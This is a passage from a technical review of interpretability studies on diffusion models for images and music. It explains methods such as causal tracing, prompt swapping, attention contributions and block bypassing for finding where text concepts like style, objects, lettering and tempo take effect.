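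More familiar concepts also appeared at earlier layers. Common animals such as kangaroos could appear by layer 8, but rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. Images from DeepFloyd's T5 encoder tended to show some animal first, then a mammal, then the right species. The progression was less gradual with CLIP, in Stable Diffusion, where the first meaningful image usually already resembled the final animal.

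Toker and colleagues contrast this gradual build-up with the view that knowledge is stored in particular layers. The build-up is still compatible with the single causal state in CLIP. Restoring the first layer supplies information that all the later layers can process, so restoring one layer may be enough to recover the concept even though many layers help to build it. The images are also an imperfect measure of what a layer contains. The denoising network was trained on vectors from the final layer, so a poor image from layer 4 may mean that the information is there in a form the network can't use.

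The method also helps find where a mistake arises. For prompts with one coloured object or a simple spatial relation, about 80% of failures had a correct image at some earlier layer. Prompts with two coloured objects failed in different ways. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced each object in the right colour, but the final layer didn't combine them. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. This supports Podell and colleagues' suspicion that some swapped colours come from the text encoder.

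#### How much one token holds

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (*Follow the Flow*, 2025) tested the text encoder's output token by token. They encoded the whole prompt, kept the vectors of one or more tokens, and replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt made entirely of padding. Their main results are for FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. In 89% of cases, at least one token of a word or name was enough by itself to produce the thing named, and usually only one or two of the tokens could do this. For example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican.

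The other tokens were largely redundant. When Kaplan and colleagues removed them, about 98% of the prompts that had worked still worked, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. This agrees with the tracing in Stable Diffusion, where one subject token also accounted for most of the effect. FLUX mainly uses T5, in which tokens can draw on their neighbours in both directions, so there is no special reason for the meaning to collect in the last token.

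Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a word's vector contains information about other words in the prompt. In 89% of 15,950 pairs, they found no visible trace of the other word. For example, "dog" taken from "a green dog" showed no green. In the remaining 11%, information did pass between the words, sometimes causing errors. "Pool" taken from "a pool by a table" produced a pool table, and a zebra near a bus station became a zebra crossing.

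This can be reconciled with the evidence that the attention map for "car" contains traces of the car's colour. A classifier can detect a trace that is too weak to colour a picture, and the classifier results come from Stable Diffusion, whose CLIP encoder works differently.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, went further and removed the context. For each word in a prompt, they collected unrelated sentences with the same word at the same position and averaged the word's vectors across them. In "a white box on a black box", the averaged vector for the first "box" encodes the word and its position, but not that the box is white. They tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, and used another AI model to compare the images. The averaged vectors performed about as well as the full text embedding, including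 on prompts that test counting, spatial relations and matching colours to objects.

In these models, then, the denoising network can determine on its own which box is white. This seems to differ from the older models, where relations between objects emerged only in the last layers of the text encoder. Joint attention may be one reason, since it lets text tokens keep exchanging information inside the denoising network. Another may be the difference in methods, since Spingarn and colleagues averaged vectors from the encoder's final layer, which the denoising network is trained to use. Running their test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 would help separate the two explanations.

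#### Padding tokens

*Padding Tone* tested whether padding tokens, which fill up a short prompt, carry concepts. It kept either the prompt tokens or the padding tokens and replaced the rest with vectors from an all-padding prompt. It generated ten images for each of 500 prompts and used KID to compare the results with images from the full embedding. KID is related to FID but works better on small collections, and lower values mean more similar images.

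In Stable Diffusion 2, the prompt tokens alone gave a KID of 0.02 and the padding alone 31.09, so the padding contained almost nothing useful. In LLaMA-UNet, which connects a language model to a U-Net, the padding did better, with 0.48 against 7.37 for the prompt tokens. The difference seems to depend on whether the text encoder was trained along with the image model. Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use text encoders that stayed frozen, and the padding carries little information. In LLaMA-UNet and an early latent diffusion model, training also adjusted the text encoder, so it could learn to use the padding.

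FLUX uses its padding tokens during denoising. When the experimenters replaced the prompt tokens before every attention block at every step, so that the image could draw only on the padding, the CLIP score with the prompt was 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for an all-padding prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy picture that otherwise didn't match the prompt well. The padding tokens started with little information about the prompt and gained more inside the denoising network. At least some of the high attention on padding in FLUX is therefore useful, and an experiment limited to the text encoder's output would miss the information these tokens gain later.

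### One cross-attention output that repairs a shape

Restoring a single cross-attention output can sometimes change the whole result. *Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that build a three-dimensional surface from a sparse set of points. The points are the condition, and they enter the denoising network through cross-attention, much as a prompt does. Moving them very slightly along the surface could break the output into more than a hundred pieces. In WaLa, the model studied most closely, a search for such failures found one for 89.9% of 1,030 scanned household objects.

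Most of the tracing used a sphere described by 400 points. The program saved activations from a run that produced one connected sphere and copied them, one at a time, into a run that produced a sphere in pieces. WaLa has 32 blocks and runs for eight steps, and the condition enters each block through both cross-attention and adaptive layer normalisation, which gives 32 × 8 × 2 = 512 sites. Only the cross-attention output of block 4 (counting from 0) at the first step repaired the sphere.

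The results contrast sharply with those for Stable Diffusion, but the experiments differ in important ways. In Stable Diffusion, adding noise to "van gogh" removes the style from the input to every cross-attention layer, so a single restored layer has to supply much of the missing information. In WaLa, the two sets of points are nearly the same and the model is close to a tipping point between a sphere and fragments, so a small correction can be enough. Plattner and colleagues found that the runs leading to each outcome separate from the second step onwards, which helps to explain why a repair at the first step works so well. They could also score the result by counting pieces, without CLIP, and they restored one step at a time, whereas Basu and colleagues restored a layer at all steps.

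A wider scan covered 19 activations in each block, including self-attention, feed-forward layers and the image vectors that pass from block to block, for a total of 4,864 restorations for each of three random seeds. Restoring self-attention or adaptive layer normalisation never repaired the sphere. Restoring feed-forward layers in the first and last blocks repaired it at a few later steps, but the results were less round. At the first step, restoring the image vectors as they entered block 4 or any later block also repaired the sphere.

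The sphere survives if the image vectors entering block 4 are healthy, even though block 4 then reads the harmful points. If those vectors are unhealthy, a healthy cross-attention output at block 4 can also preserve the sphere. The output of block 4 is therefore a good place to intervene, but it is not the only carrier of the difference.

Plattner and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, by copying activations from the failing run into the healthy one. No single cross-attention output, including block 4's, damaged the sphere at any step. Copying the image vectors that left block 4 at the first step did damage it. One cross-attention output can therefore prevent the failure but cannot cause it, because the rest of the healthy run restores the shape.

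Removing the difference between the output's healthy and unhealthy versions along its 20 strongest directions repaired the sphere for all 100 random seeds. Four kinds of control, including random noise of the same size and uniform shrinking, failed in all 3,200 runs, so the repair depends on the direction of the change and not just its size. A related method weakens the lesser directions of the same output and needs no healthy run for comparison. It repaired 98.3% of WaLa's failures on the household objects.

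Deleting the output of block 4 also repaired the sphere in WaLa, which has 31 other cross-attention layers to supply the condition. That output was evidently carrying something harmful, and the model could produce a sphere without it. In the second model, Make-A-Shape, which has only eight cross-attention layers, deleting the corresponding output made matters worse: 8 of 100 runs gave a connected shape, compared with 25 without the deletion.

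## Giving chosen layers or steps a different prompt

Causal tracing copies activations from a run that already contains the concept, so it may restore the concept partly by copying the picture. Prompt swapping avoids this by changing only the text given to chosen cross-attention layers.

In a small experiment, *P+* divided Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers into coarse layers, which work on small grids, and fine layers, which work on large ones. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. With the prompts swapped, it drew a green cube. The object came from the coarse layers' prompt and the colour from the fine layers' prompt. The text encoder had passed on both words of each prompt, so the selection must have happened in the denoising network.

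### Sliding a neutral prompt through the network

Basu and colleagues (2024) made prompt swapping systematic with LocoGen, an algorithm that searches for the group of neighbouring cross-attention layers where changing the prompt most affects a chosen attribute.

1. The researchers collect $N$ prompts with the attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". For each one they write a target prompt without it, such as "a painting of a house". For facts, the target prompt contains the updated fact.
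2. They choose a width $m$. The first $m$ cross-attention layers receive the target prompt, the others keep the original, and the model generates one image for each of the $N$ prompts.
3. They move this window along by one layer and generate the images again, until the window reaches the last layer. A model with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M-m+1$ window positions.
4. They average the CLIP scores for each position. The lowest average wins for styles and objects, and the highest wins for facts, where the scores compare the images with the target prompts.

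For a style, the winning window therefore starts at layer

$$l^* = \arg\min_{l}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\left(x_i^{(l)},\, T_i\right)$$

where $T_i$ is an original prompt, $x_i^{(l)}$ is the image made with the window at layer $l$, and $s$ is the CLIP score.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, which form 120 possible pairs, but only 15 of those pairs are adjacent. Searching only adjacent layers saves a lot of computing, but it means LocoGen can't find two layers that act together from opposite ends of the network. LocoGen also picks a best window even when no window makes much difference, so someone has to look at the images.

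Basu and colleagues give examples for several models, including OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. The table shows the layer where they swapped the prompt.

| Model | Styles of Van Gogh and Monet | R2-D2 (an object) | US president or British monarch (a fact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
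| SDXL | 45 | 45 | 45 |

These numbers are only a rough guide to position, because the study's main text and appendices differ in their layer numbering and values of $m$. In SDXL, for example, layer 45 of 70 is in block up.0.1 if layers are counted in the order the image passes through them, but in the next block, up.0.2, if the middle block is counted last, as some software does.

*One-Step is Enough* provides separate evidence that up.0.1 matters for style. It removed SDXL Turbo's 11 transformer blocks one at a time and compared the pictures. Most colours and textures seemed to come from up.0.1, while removing down.2.1 changed the composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Removing a whole block is a cruder test than swapping its prompt because it also removes the block's self-attention and feed-forward layers.

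*Abstract-LoRA* (2026) used prompt swapping to separate a subject from its background in SDXL. The original prompt described a woman taking a selfie against a plain background. Giving one block a different prompt changed the woman but not the background, while giving another block a prompt with a complex background changed only the background. The evidence is example pictures without success rates, but it suggests that objects and backgrounds can depend on different blocks.

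DeepFloyd's results were less consistent. Basu and colleagues show four prompts, two with painters' styles and two about heads of state, and the effective layers were 6, 12 and 16, depending on the prompt. A layer that controls the output for one prompt may therefore have little effect for another, which may be related to why weight edits later failed in this model.

To check LocoGen's choices, Basu and colleagues asked people to rate 132 pairs of images on a five-point scale. Each pair had one ordinary image and one made with the swap. Of the ratings, 92.58% were above 1, so the swap nearly always had some visible effect on the attribute. But it often didn't remove the attribute completely. For style, only 37.5% of the ratings were 4 or higher.

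### Why swapping can find a layer that restoring misses

In causal tracing, most cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion could not restore any attribute on their own, but LocoGen found small groups of cross-attention layers that could remove an attribute. A toy case shows how both results can be right.

Suppose four cross-attention layers add 1, 1, 4 and 2 units of a style, and the style becomes visible when the total reaches 5.

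| Layer | Units it adds | Total after swapping only this layer's prompt | Total after restoring only this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The total is normally 8. Giving layer 3 a neutral prompt reduces the total to 4, and the style disappears. Causal tracing instead starts from a corrupted run with a total of 0 and restores one layer at a time. Restoring even layer 3 raises the total only to 4, so the style never returns and causal tracing identifies no layer as responsible for it.

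Neither study tested this explanation. In a real model, the layers' contributions don't simply add up, because each layer's output changes the queries of later layers. But restoring layers 3 and 4 together gives 6 units in the toy case, so if the explanation is right, causal tracing should succeed with some groups of cross-attention layers where it fails with single ones. A fair comparison would use the same model, prompts and windows for both methods. The studies also differ in how they remove the concept, since causal tracing adds noise to the prompt and LocoGen replaces it with another sensible prompt.

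*AttnMod* (2024) switched off cross-attention in a single block of Stable Diffusion and found that the picture hardly changed. In the toy case, switching off layer 1, 2 or 4 would also leave the style visible, but switching off layer 3 would not. Perhaps the real model has no layer as dominant as layer 3. Or a neutral prompt may do more than remove a layer's contribution. A layer that receives "a painting of a house" may push the picture towards an ordinary painting, whereas a layer that is switched off adds nothing.

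If neither method finds a location for a concept, several layers may be contributing to it equally. For example, if each of the four layers added 3 units, swapping one would leave 9 and restoring one would give 3, so neither result would cross the threshold.

### Lettering inside pictures

Lettering is a good test case because a program can read the word in the picture, so the result doesn't depend on CLIP. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) searched SDXL, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3 for the layers that determine which word appears on a sign, a book cover or a schoolbag (*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*).

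They first ran each model on a target prompt, such as 'A sign that says "STOP"', and saved the keys and values that every layer computed from the text. Then they generated a picture from a source prompt with a different word, and replaced the text keys and values in one layer with the saved ones. In SDXL this amounts to giving that layer the target prompt.

In Stable Diffusion 3, joint attention lets the text vectors pick up information from the image, so the saved keys and values may contain traces of the other picture. Replacing them also affects the text tokens that later blocks receive. If the replacement works at a single layer, that layer is therefore a place where new text can enter, and later layers may help carry it further.

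The search used 200 prompts. Half were simple signs, and half were more varied, such as a garden of flowers with a word written in it. An optical character recognition (OCR) program read the letters, and the score was F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of letters in the picture that belong to the word, and recall is the share of the word's letters that appear in the picture. The researchers avoided AI models that interpret the whole image because these tended to guess a word from its surroundings even when the word wasn't there.

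The effective layers for lettering were layers 55, 56 and 57 out of 70 in SDXL, layer 17 out of 22 in DeepFloyd, and layer 10 out of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. In each model, these layers contain less than 1% of the parameters. The layers LocoGen identified in DeepFloyd varied from prompt to prompt, so the same model may have a stable location for lettering but not for artistic style.

Staniszewski and colleagues also varied the number of layers that received the new word in SDXL. The last column of the table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the new image and the original, which is 1 when they are identical.

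| Layers with the new word | F1 for the old word | F1 for the new word | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55 and 56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55 to 57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 54 to 63 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| All 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

A wrong word still scores about 0.19, since most words share some letters. SDXL is also bad at spelling and reaches only 0.34 when every layer receives the right word. Changing the prompt in just the three layers provides 0.13 of the possible 0.15 gain, and alters the rest of the picture much less than changing it in all 70 layers.

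The row for layer 55 fits the toy case, since changing this layer alone weakened the old word but barely introduced the new one. This suggests that removing a contribution can be easier than supplying the whole word. In DeepFloyd, however, changing a single layer was enough to introduce the new word. Replacing the text in layer 17 raised the new word's F1 from 0.24 to 0.48, close to the 0.55 that the original word scored before the change. The explanation for the missing cross-attention layers in causal tracing therefore can't apply to every model and concept.

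In another test, the chosen layers received a prompt that changed both the word and the scene. For example, they might get 'A book cover with text "Love"' while the other layers kept 'A sign that says "STOP"'. The images showed the word from the chosen layers' prompt in the scene from the other layers' prompt. In SDXL, the CLIP score with the original scene was 0.72, compared with 0.73 when all layers received the same prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues conclude that the chosen layers respond only to the part of the prompt about lettering. That may be too strong, because SDXL's other 67 layers were still supplying the original scene and could have outweighed anything the three chosen layers added. Removing the scene from the prompt for those 67 layers would show whether the three chosen layers can supply one.

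For a more independent check, the researchers trained SDXL on 74,285 images containing text, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices alongside them. When they trained only the three located layers, the lettering improved and the pictures stayed varied. Training all the cross-attention layers soon made the pictures much less varied and less faithful to their prompts, and a larger training set didn't prevent this. Other groups of three neighbouring layers worked much less well, and some made the lettering worse than before training.

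The text requested for a sign can also affect the rest of the picture, through layers other than the one that controls which letters appear. Staniszewski and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3 for a young man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign with an insult. Replacing the insult with milder words in the prompt for every layer made his expression less angry and more neutral. Replacing it only in layer 10, the located layer, changed the sign but did not make his face more neutral.

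### Voices, instruments and tempo

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, repeated the exchange of keys and values in three text-to-music models. AudioLDM2 uses a U-Net, while Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step use transformers with cross-attention. In these models, the positions that attend to the text are moments in a recording rather than points in a picture.

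The researchers took captions of real music and replaced one concept with a counterpart, such as a female voice with a male one, fast with slow, or a violin with a trumpet. They also tested moods and genres. They generated up to 2,048 recordings per concept, using up to 256 captions with eight random seeds each. To measure how well each recording matched the concept, they used models that compare audio with text, as CLIP does for images.

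The impact of layer $l$ on concept $c$ is

$$I(l,c) = \frac{s_l - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

where $s_l$ is the match with the concept when only layer $l$ receives the prompt that contains it, $s_{\text{none}}$ is the match when no layer does, and $s_{\text{all}}$ is the match when every layer does. If these are 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, the impact is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, which means that one layer produces 30% of the full effect. This measures what a layer can supply, as causal tracing does, but the other layers receive a sensible alternative prompt and not a noisy one.

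Staniszewski and colleagues averaged each layer's impact over concepts and kept the layers that reached at least 0.10. These were layers 45 to 51 of 64 in AudioLDM2, 12 to 14 of 24 in Stable Audio Open, and 7 and 8 of 24 in Ace-Step. The researchers call such a group a "semantic bottleneck" because the same few layers affected voices, instruments, tempo, mood and genre.

A threshold of 0.10 is quite low for a bottleneck, and averaging favours layers that affect many concepts a little. A layer with an impact of 0.9 on one concept and zero on nine others would average 0.09 and fall below the threshold. The steering experiments provide stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the difference between cross-attention outputs for prompts with and without a concept, and added this vector to the outputs while the model generated new music. In each model, they tried this on all the layers, only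 the located ones, and all except the located ones.

For the same amount of change to the rest of the music, steering only the located layers changed the concept most. Steering all the other layers instead usually had almost no effect on the concept, and for female vocals it could even make the match worse. In Ace-Step, steering the 22 other layers together could not match the effect of steering the two located ones. This also partly addresses the worry about the threshold, because many small contributions outside the bottleneck should have added up if they mattered much.

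The researchers measured the trade-off as the area under a curve that plots the change in the concept against how well the rest of the music is preserved. In Ace-Step, limiting this kind of steering to the two located layers raised the score from 0.075 to 0.104, averaged over nine concepts. When listeners rated how well an edit introduced the concept without damaging the music, they also favoured steering only those two layers, preferring it in 47% of comparisons, while they preferred steering every layer in 15%.

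The advantage didn't extend to every method. Concept Sliders, which train a small change to the weights, scored 21% lower when the researchers restricted them to the same two layers. Another method switches partway through generation to a prompt describing the concept. Restricting the new prompt to the two layers lowered its score by 19%, although this drop was within the margin of error. So the layers with the largest effect in a search are not necessarily the best for every intervention.

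The contrast between audio and image models seems weaker than Staniszewski and colleagues suggest. They say that different kinds of concept share a bottleneck in audio models but mostly depend on different layers in image models. However, LocoGen's examples used layer 45 of SDXL for styles, objects and facts, and layer 6 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for objects and facts. Lettering in SDXL's images does depend on other layers, but the audio study didn't test anything comparable, such as the exact words of a song.

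### Which steps use the prompt

The searches for layers changed the prompt at every or nearly every step. One can also change it in all layers but only at some steps. In *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion models the real prompt for some of the 25 steps and an empty prompt for the rest. They measured the results on COCO images using FID, where lower is better.

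| Model | Prompt at all 25 steps | Prompt at the first 10 only | Prompt at the last 15 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 37.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 53.3 |
| SDXL | 24.6 | 23.2 | 108.7 |

Removing the prompt after step 10 slightly improved the FID, while withholding it until then made the FID much worse. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the prompt for only the first five steps was enough to reach an FID of 20.9, but using it for only three raised the FID to 29.3.

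The damage from a late prompt depends on how late it comes. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues used 100 steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and withheld the prompt for the first 25, the FID rose only from 22.2 to 26.4. With 50 steps and no prompt for the first 20, it rose from 22.4 to 48.4. The network can apparently still adjust the picture after a quarter of the steps, but much less well after 40%.

The improvement from removing the prompt late is harder to interpret. FID doesn't check whether each image matches its prompt. An empty prompt also switches off classifier-free guidance. If both runs receive the empty prompt, the guided estimate becomes

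$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

so the late steps lose the text and the guidance together. Another result in the same study helps to separate the two. A method called Adaptive Guidance stops the guidance early but keeps the prompt, and it lowered SDXL's FID from 24.6 to 23.3. This is almost the same as the 23.2 after removing the prompt, so the improvement may come mostly from less guidance.

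Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tracked the outputs of the cross-attention layers for 1,000 captions. The difference between the outputs at consecutive steps fell towards zero within the first five to ten steps. They conclude that cross-attention plans the content early and becomes almost irrelevant afterwards. But a layer with a constant output may still matter, since it could add the same useful vector at every step.

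Their method for faster generation, TGATE, works even if this is the case. At a chosen step, it saves the output of each cross-attention layer, averaged over the runs with and without the prompt. From then on, it adds this saved output instead of computing cross-attention again. Some information from the prompt therefore still enters the picture, but that information is no longer updated as the picture changes.

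On an older graphics card, freezing SDXL's cross-attention after step 10 cut the time per image from 53.2 to 34.2 seconds and improved the FID from 24.6 to 23.4. Freezing PixArt-α's cross-attention after step 15 cut its time from 61.5 to 47.6 seconds with almost no change in FID. Freezing it after step 10 saved another seven seconds but raised the FID from 9.7 to 11.3.

The time TGATE saves is a poor measure of how much computation cross-attention takes. After the freeze, the runs with and without the prompt would use the same saved output, so TGATE needs only one of them. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, skipping cross-attention cuts the operations in a single run through the network by about 4%, from 0.761 trillion to 0.73 trillion. Nearly all of the saving in this model comes from dropping the second run.

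Text alignment got slightly worse. On DPG-Bench, where another model answers questions about whether the picture contains what the prompt describes, SDXL's score fell from 74.9 to 72.4 and PixArt-α's from 72.5 to 70.6. The frozen versions tended to produce simpler patterns and objects, and occasionally changed the shape of an object, such as a bowl. Late cross-attention therefore does contribute to the image in these models, mainly to the details.

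Self-attention showed the opposite pattern. In a 20-step test of PixArt-α with cross-attention frozen after step 10, reusing self-attention outputs during the first half raised the FID from 10.1 to 11.5, while reusing them during the second half raised it to 17.0. The early steps depend more on the text, and the later ones more on the exchange of information between parts of the picture. *TSGate* (2026) also stresses the early interaction between image and text, and builds diffusion transformers that control attention according to the step.

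The right cut-off probably depends on the concept. In the lettering study, Staniszewski and colleagues left the first few steps unchanged and introduced the new word afterwards. In SDXL, skipping the first 4 of 50 steps left the new word's F1 score on simple signs at 0.34, and the rest of the picture changed slightly less. The model had not yet determined the letters at that stage, although other studies suggest that it had begun to determine the composition. In Stable Diffusion 3, however, skipping the first 2 of 28 steps lowered the score on simple signs from 0.68 to 0.53.

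## Measuring what each text token adds in diffusion transformers

Searching for a concept by prompt swapping is slow because the model has to generate new images for every group of layers. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) first measured how much a concept's words add to the image in each block, which takes only ordinary runs of the model. They then swapped prompts only as a final check, in the blocks that scored highest. They tested PixArt-α and SANA, which have separate cross-attention layers, and FLUX, which uses joint attention.

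### From attention weight to attention contribution

An attention map leaves out the value vectors and the output projection, and the attention contribution includes both. Write $W_V^h$ for the value matrix of head $h$, and $W_O^h$ for the part of the output projection that acts on that head. At image position $i$, the layer adds

$$\sum_h W_O^h \sum_j a_{ij}^h W_V^h c_j = \sum_j \left(\sum_h a_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h c_j\right)$$

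The two sides differ only in the order of addition. On the right, the bracket contains everything that token $j$ adds at position $i$, and the length of that vector is the token's attention contribution:

$$C_{ij} = \left\lVert \sum_h a_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h c_j \right\rVert$$

In joint attention, the token's current vector takes the place of $c_j$, and the image tokens add terms of their own.

Adding a second head to the layer in the toy example shows how this can reorder the tokens at position 1, where the ball is forming. The table lists the vectors after the output projection, rounded.

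| | "a" | "red" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in head 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Weight in head 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Vector from head 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0, 1.0) | (0, 0.7, −0.7) |
| Vector from head 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, −0.6, 0.6) |
| Sum | (0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (0, 0.1, −0.1) |
| Attention contribution | 0 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

"Ball" has more than twice the average weight of "red" but less than a tenth of its contribution, because the contributions from its two heads nearly cancel. This is why one has to add the heads' contributions before taking the length. Adding the lengths for each head instead would give "ball" 1.8 and "red" 1.9, hiding the cancellation.

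The contribution is still only the length of a token's vector, so it doesn't show whether the vector reinforces or opposes the rest of the layer's output, which mattered in the language models discussed earlier. It also doesn't show whether later blocks use the vector.

Value vectors matter for comparing blocks as well as words. *Seg4Diff* found that in certain blocks of Stable Diffusion 3, particularly the ninth, the text tokens' value vectors are much longer than the image tokens'. The researchers then blurred the weights with which image tokens attend to text, one block at a time. In their examples, blurring the weights in blocks where words and image regions were well aligned produced pictures that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring them in other blocks changed little.

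The same variation can distort a ranking of blocks. A block that gives every word a long value vector may rank highly for "Van Gogh" even if it does nothing specific to that name. Subtracting the contribution of a neutral word in the same position would help correct for this, as would changing the prompt and checking the effect on the image.

### Choosing blocks and checking them

Zarei and colleagues built a dataset called LOCK for their tests. It covers six categories of concept: artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, famous places, animals and unsafe content. The dataset pairs prompts that contain a specific concept with neutral versions that leave it out.

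1. The model generates pictures from prompts that contain the concept. In every block, the program records the attention contribution of the concept's own tokens and averages it over image positions and prompts.
2. The researchers rank the blocks by this average and keep the top $K$.
3. They swap in the neutral prompt in those $K$ blocks. If the concept disappears, the blocks were well chosen.

Unlike the layers in a LocoGen window, the $K$ blocks don't have to be neighbours.

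The third step is easy in PixArt-α and SANA because every block reads the same text embedding. In FLUX, the text vectors that reach block 30 have already passed through 30 blocks, so the text encoder's output for the neutral prompt would not be a suitable replacement. Zarei and colleagues therefore run two passes, one for each prompt, and replace the text vectors in the chosen blocks with those from the neutral pass. As in the lettering experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, these replacements can carry traces of the picture from the neutral pass.

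### How widely concepts spread

Contributions were most concentrated in SANA, where a few blocks dominated, and more spread out in PixArt-α. The spread also varied by category. In FLUX, information about animals was more spread out than information about copyrighted characters. This may be because a character's name goes with one fixed appearance, whereas a species shares most of its features with other animals, but the measurements don't test this explanation.

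The number of blocks needed to localise an artist's style varied widely within a single model. In PixArt-α, four of the 28 blocks were enough for about 80% of the styles, but Van Gogh's needed about twelve, so it was hardly localised. Van Gogh is a standard example in studies of style, including the causal tracing and LocoGen experiments on Stable Diffusion, but at least in PixArt-α, his results don't represent those for other painters.

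Removing a concept can require giving the neutral prompt to many blocks. Each block may add a small part of the concept, or several blocks may each be able to produce it alone, so that it remains until all of them receive the neutral prompt. Restoring the original prompt in one block at a time would distinguish these cases.

Zarei and colleagues tested the accuracy of this ranking shortcut by comparing it with an exhaustive search over windows of six neighbouring blocks. Swapping the prompt in the blocks with the largest contributions lowered the CLIP score by 0.0194, compared with 0.0232 for the search. The shortcut thus achieved 84% of the drop with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. Only small drops are expected, because the neutral prompt still describes most of the scene.

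This comparison slightly disadvantages the ranking, because a search that tries every window can choose the one with the largest drop. But the "exhaustive" search covers only neighbouring blocks. A 28-block model has 23 windows of six neighbouring blocks but 376,740 possible sets of six, so there may be a better set that neither method tried.

### Removing whole blocks

Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, looked for important blocks in FLUX without measuring attention at all. Each block adds its result to the vectors it receives, so one can bypass a block by passing those vectors on unchanged. They did this for one block at a time with 64 prompts, and compared each picture with the one from the complete model. With $M$ for the complete model, $M_{-\ell}$ for the model without block $\ell$, and $d$ for the similarity of two pictures, the "vitality" of the block is

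$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\left(M(s,p),\, M_{-\ell}(s,p)\right)$$

where the sum runs over the $k = 64$ pairs of a random seed $s$ and a prompt $p$. The similarity comes from DINOv2, an image-recognition network.

The vital blocks, counting from 0, were 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. *FreeFlux* (2025) describes FLUX.1-dev as 19 dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks, so the list includes both ends of the network and the last two dual-stream blocks. Bypassing block 0 produced pure noise. Bypassing block 18 changed the image's structure and the individuals in it, while bypassing block 56 changed its textures and fine details. Bypassing block 5 or 52 changed little.

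The choice of similarity measure made little difference. Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with three other measures, and all four put the same eight blocks in the top ten.

Vitality is a broader measure than attention contribution. Bypassing a block removes its feed-forward layers and its exchange of information between image positions, as well as its access to the text. Block 0 is vital because generation fails without it, which doesn't suggest that it handles Van Gogh in particular. The score also averages over all 64 prompts, so a block that matters only for lettering or only for painters' styles could easily fall outside the top ten.

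Avrahami and colleagues wanted to use the vital blocks for editing. Their method generates the original and edited pictures in parallel and, in the vital blocks, replaces the edited picture's image-token keys and values with those from the original. They tested it on 3,200 edits of COCO photographs. All the scores in the table come from CLIP, and the last column compares the direction of the change in the picture with that of the change in the text.

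| Blocks that copy from the original | Match with the new prompt | Similarity to the original picture | Match between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital blocks | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| The same number of other blocks | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All blocks | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Copying in every block reproduced the original and ignored the edit. Copying in non-vital blocks followed the new prompt slightly better but lost much of the original. The vital blocks are evidently good places to preserve an image, but this concerns the image's own content more than the prompt's words. The method also struggled to turn a photograph into an oil painting or a pencil sketch, changes that a map of where styles enter the model ought to help with.

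Avrahami and colleagues give one example that involves the text. In an edit that puts an avocado in a man's hand, image positions in the area to be edited attended strongly to "avocado" in the vital blocks, but mostly to other image positions in the other blocks.

The methods agree better on Stable Diffusion 3, where the vital blocks are 0, 7, 8 and 9. The ninth block, which stood out for its long text values, is one of these whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. The lettering study's layer 10 is either in this group or next to it, depending on the numbering. Bypassing blocks, measuring value lengths and swapping prompts therefore all identify the same stretch of the network, although the lettering search covered only one kind of concept and the other two methods covered no particular concept.

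#### Removing the text instead of the block

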